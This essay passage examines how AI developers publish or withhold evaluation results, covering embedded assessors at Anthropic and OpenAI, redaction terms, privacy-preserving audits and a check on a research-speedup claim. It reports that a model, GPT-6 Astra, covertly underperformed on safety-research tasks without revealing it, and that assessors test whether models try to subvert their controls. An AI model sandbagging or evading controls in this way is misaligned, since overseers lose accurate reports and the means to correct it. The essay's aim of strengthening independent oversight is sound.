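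Results that hurt a developer are more believable when the developer publishes them itself, because it had a reason to hide them. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when the work was framed as safety research and 16% when similar work was framed as capabilities research. The model did not reveal that it was doing worse on the safety work. OpenAI also acted against its own interest when it withdrew its recommendation for SWE-Bench Pro, because models' scores on it were rising fast and offered a simple way to advertise progress.

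A company can benefit from publishing a result that makes it look bad, because doing so can make its other statements more believable or support regulation it wants. Such a result is good evidence that the particular problem exists, but it doesn't show that the company publishes all its bad results.

An outsider with access to private records can check directly for missing results. METR could tell that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer because Anthropic had given it non-public material. How much this helps the public depends on what the outsider is allowed to see and publish.

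### The access that assessors have

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR staff access similar to that of its employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six of them work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

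Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. It also says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should not hold equity in the company.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes what each organisation will do.

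| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and internal use | Six people for four months. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
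| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | The first phase covers only that run. |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. |

OpenAI can ask assessors to redact confidential information and delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay can prevent someone from exploiting a flaw, but customers may meanwhile use a faulty system without knowing what the assessor found.

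Apollo Research says that OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's staff can also explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has a similar right. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it accepts no payment for the pilot and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides whether they get any further access.

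These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx argues that evaluators learn from employees what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

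Redactions can remove very little or almost everything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes.

In METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider power than the one described in October. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

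None of the published terms guarantee assessors a sample of customers' conversations or a chance to recalculate a developer's success rates. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on training and internal use. The list of records Transluce can see includes transcripts from training and tests but doesn't mention customers' chats. Apollo Research will study OpenAI's internal use, which produces deployment data only about the company's own staff. METR's team at Anthropic has broader access, but its task is to assess risk, not to check how well Claude does customers' work.

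Assessors may still see data on real use. In a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR listed the observed behaviour of deployed models among the evidence Anthropic cited. But a company that selects evidence to support its case may leave out unfavourable records, and an assessor would find these only by drawing a random sample.

Access also remains voluntary. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing. Anthropic has promised to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

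### Reasons for withholding data

Developers have good reasons to withhold some data. Sheahan and Carroll point out that users' conversations are private, so companies usually can't share them with outside researchers. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. A company may also worry that readers will compare its figures with a competitor's even though the two companies define success differently.

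Each reason justifies withholding only certain kinds of information:

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What the developer could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Conversations, and figures for very small groups | Overall success and failure rates |
| Trade secrets | Training methods and detailed customer data | Rates that an auditor has checked against the private records |
| Misuse | Instructions for an attack or for avoiding a safeguard | How often such attacks succeed |
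| Misleading comparisons | A simple ranking against competitors | Rates with definitions, exclusions and the amount of use |

Privacy is a weak reason for a developer to withhold an overall failure rate, because aggregate rates protect privacy well when the groups are large. It is a stronger reason to withhold a detailed breakdown. One technique, differential privacy, adds a random amount to each published count so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. If that amount is typically about 20, a count of 5,000 failures in a million conversations would be off by about 0.4%, which hardly matters, but a count of 30 failures at one small firm would become almost useless.

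An auditor could check a developer's reported success rate without publishing any conversations. If the auditor draws 400 sessions at random and judges them independently, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a claimed success rate of 75% from a true rate of 60%. The auditor must choose the sample, because 400 sessions picked by the developer would reveal little about the rest. Publishing success rates by industry might still show competitors which customers to approach, so a developer could reasonably publish broader categories than the auditor sees.

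Datasets of conversations shared with consent, such as WildChat, let outsiders do more than check a single number, but people who agree to share may avoid sensitive subjects. Sheahan and Carroll propose that laboratories compare these open datasets with their private data and publish how well the results match. If a developer found that its model failed twice as often in private use as on the open data, outsiders could roughly adjust for this when testing other models. They would need updated comparisons as use changed.

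### A checklist applied to one claim

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly increased research speed, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report that METR read.

| Question | Answer for this claim |
|---|---|
| What does the figure measure? | The speed of Anthropic's research compared with its speed without AI, which the company can only estimate |
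| Who measured it? | Anthropic, using its own models and staff |
| Which result would benefit the company? | Either could. A high factor advertises the models, and a low one makes them seem less dangerous. |
| Does the public wording include the uncertainty? | No. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low. It added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". |
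| Did an outsider check it? | Yes. METR used private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. |
| Can other readers check it? | Only to a small extent, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's related assessment. |
| Would a misleading statement carry a penalty? | Possibly, if a court decided that it concerned catastrophic risk and that Anthropic had no reasonable grounds for it |

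METR's figure of 1.97 is consistent with Anthropic's claim of "less than two", but is only 1.5% below that limit. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference could affect how worried a reader should be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's claim is therefore reasonable evidence that AI had roughly doubled the speed of its research, but poor evidence that the true factor was below two.
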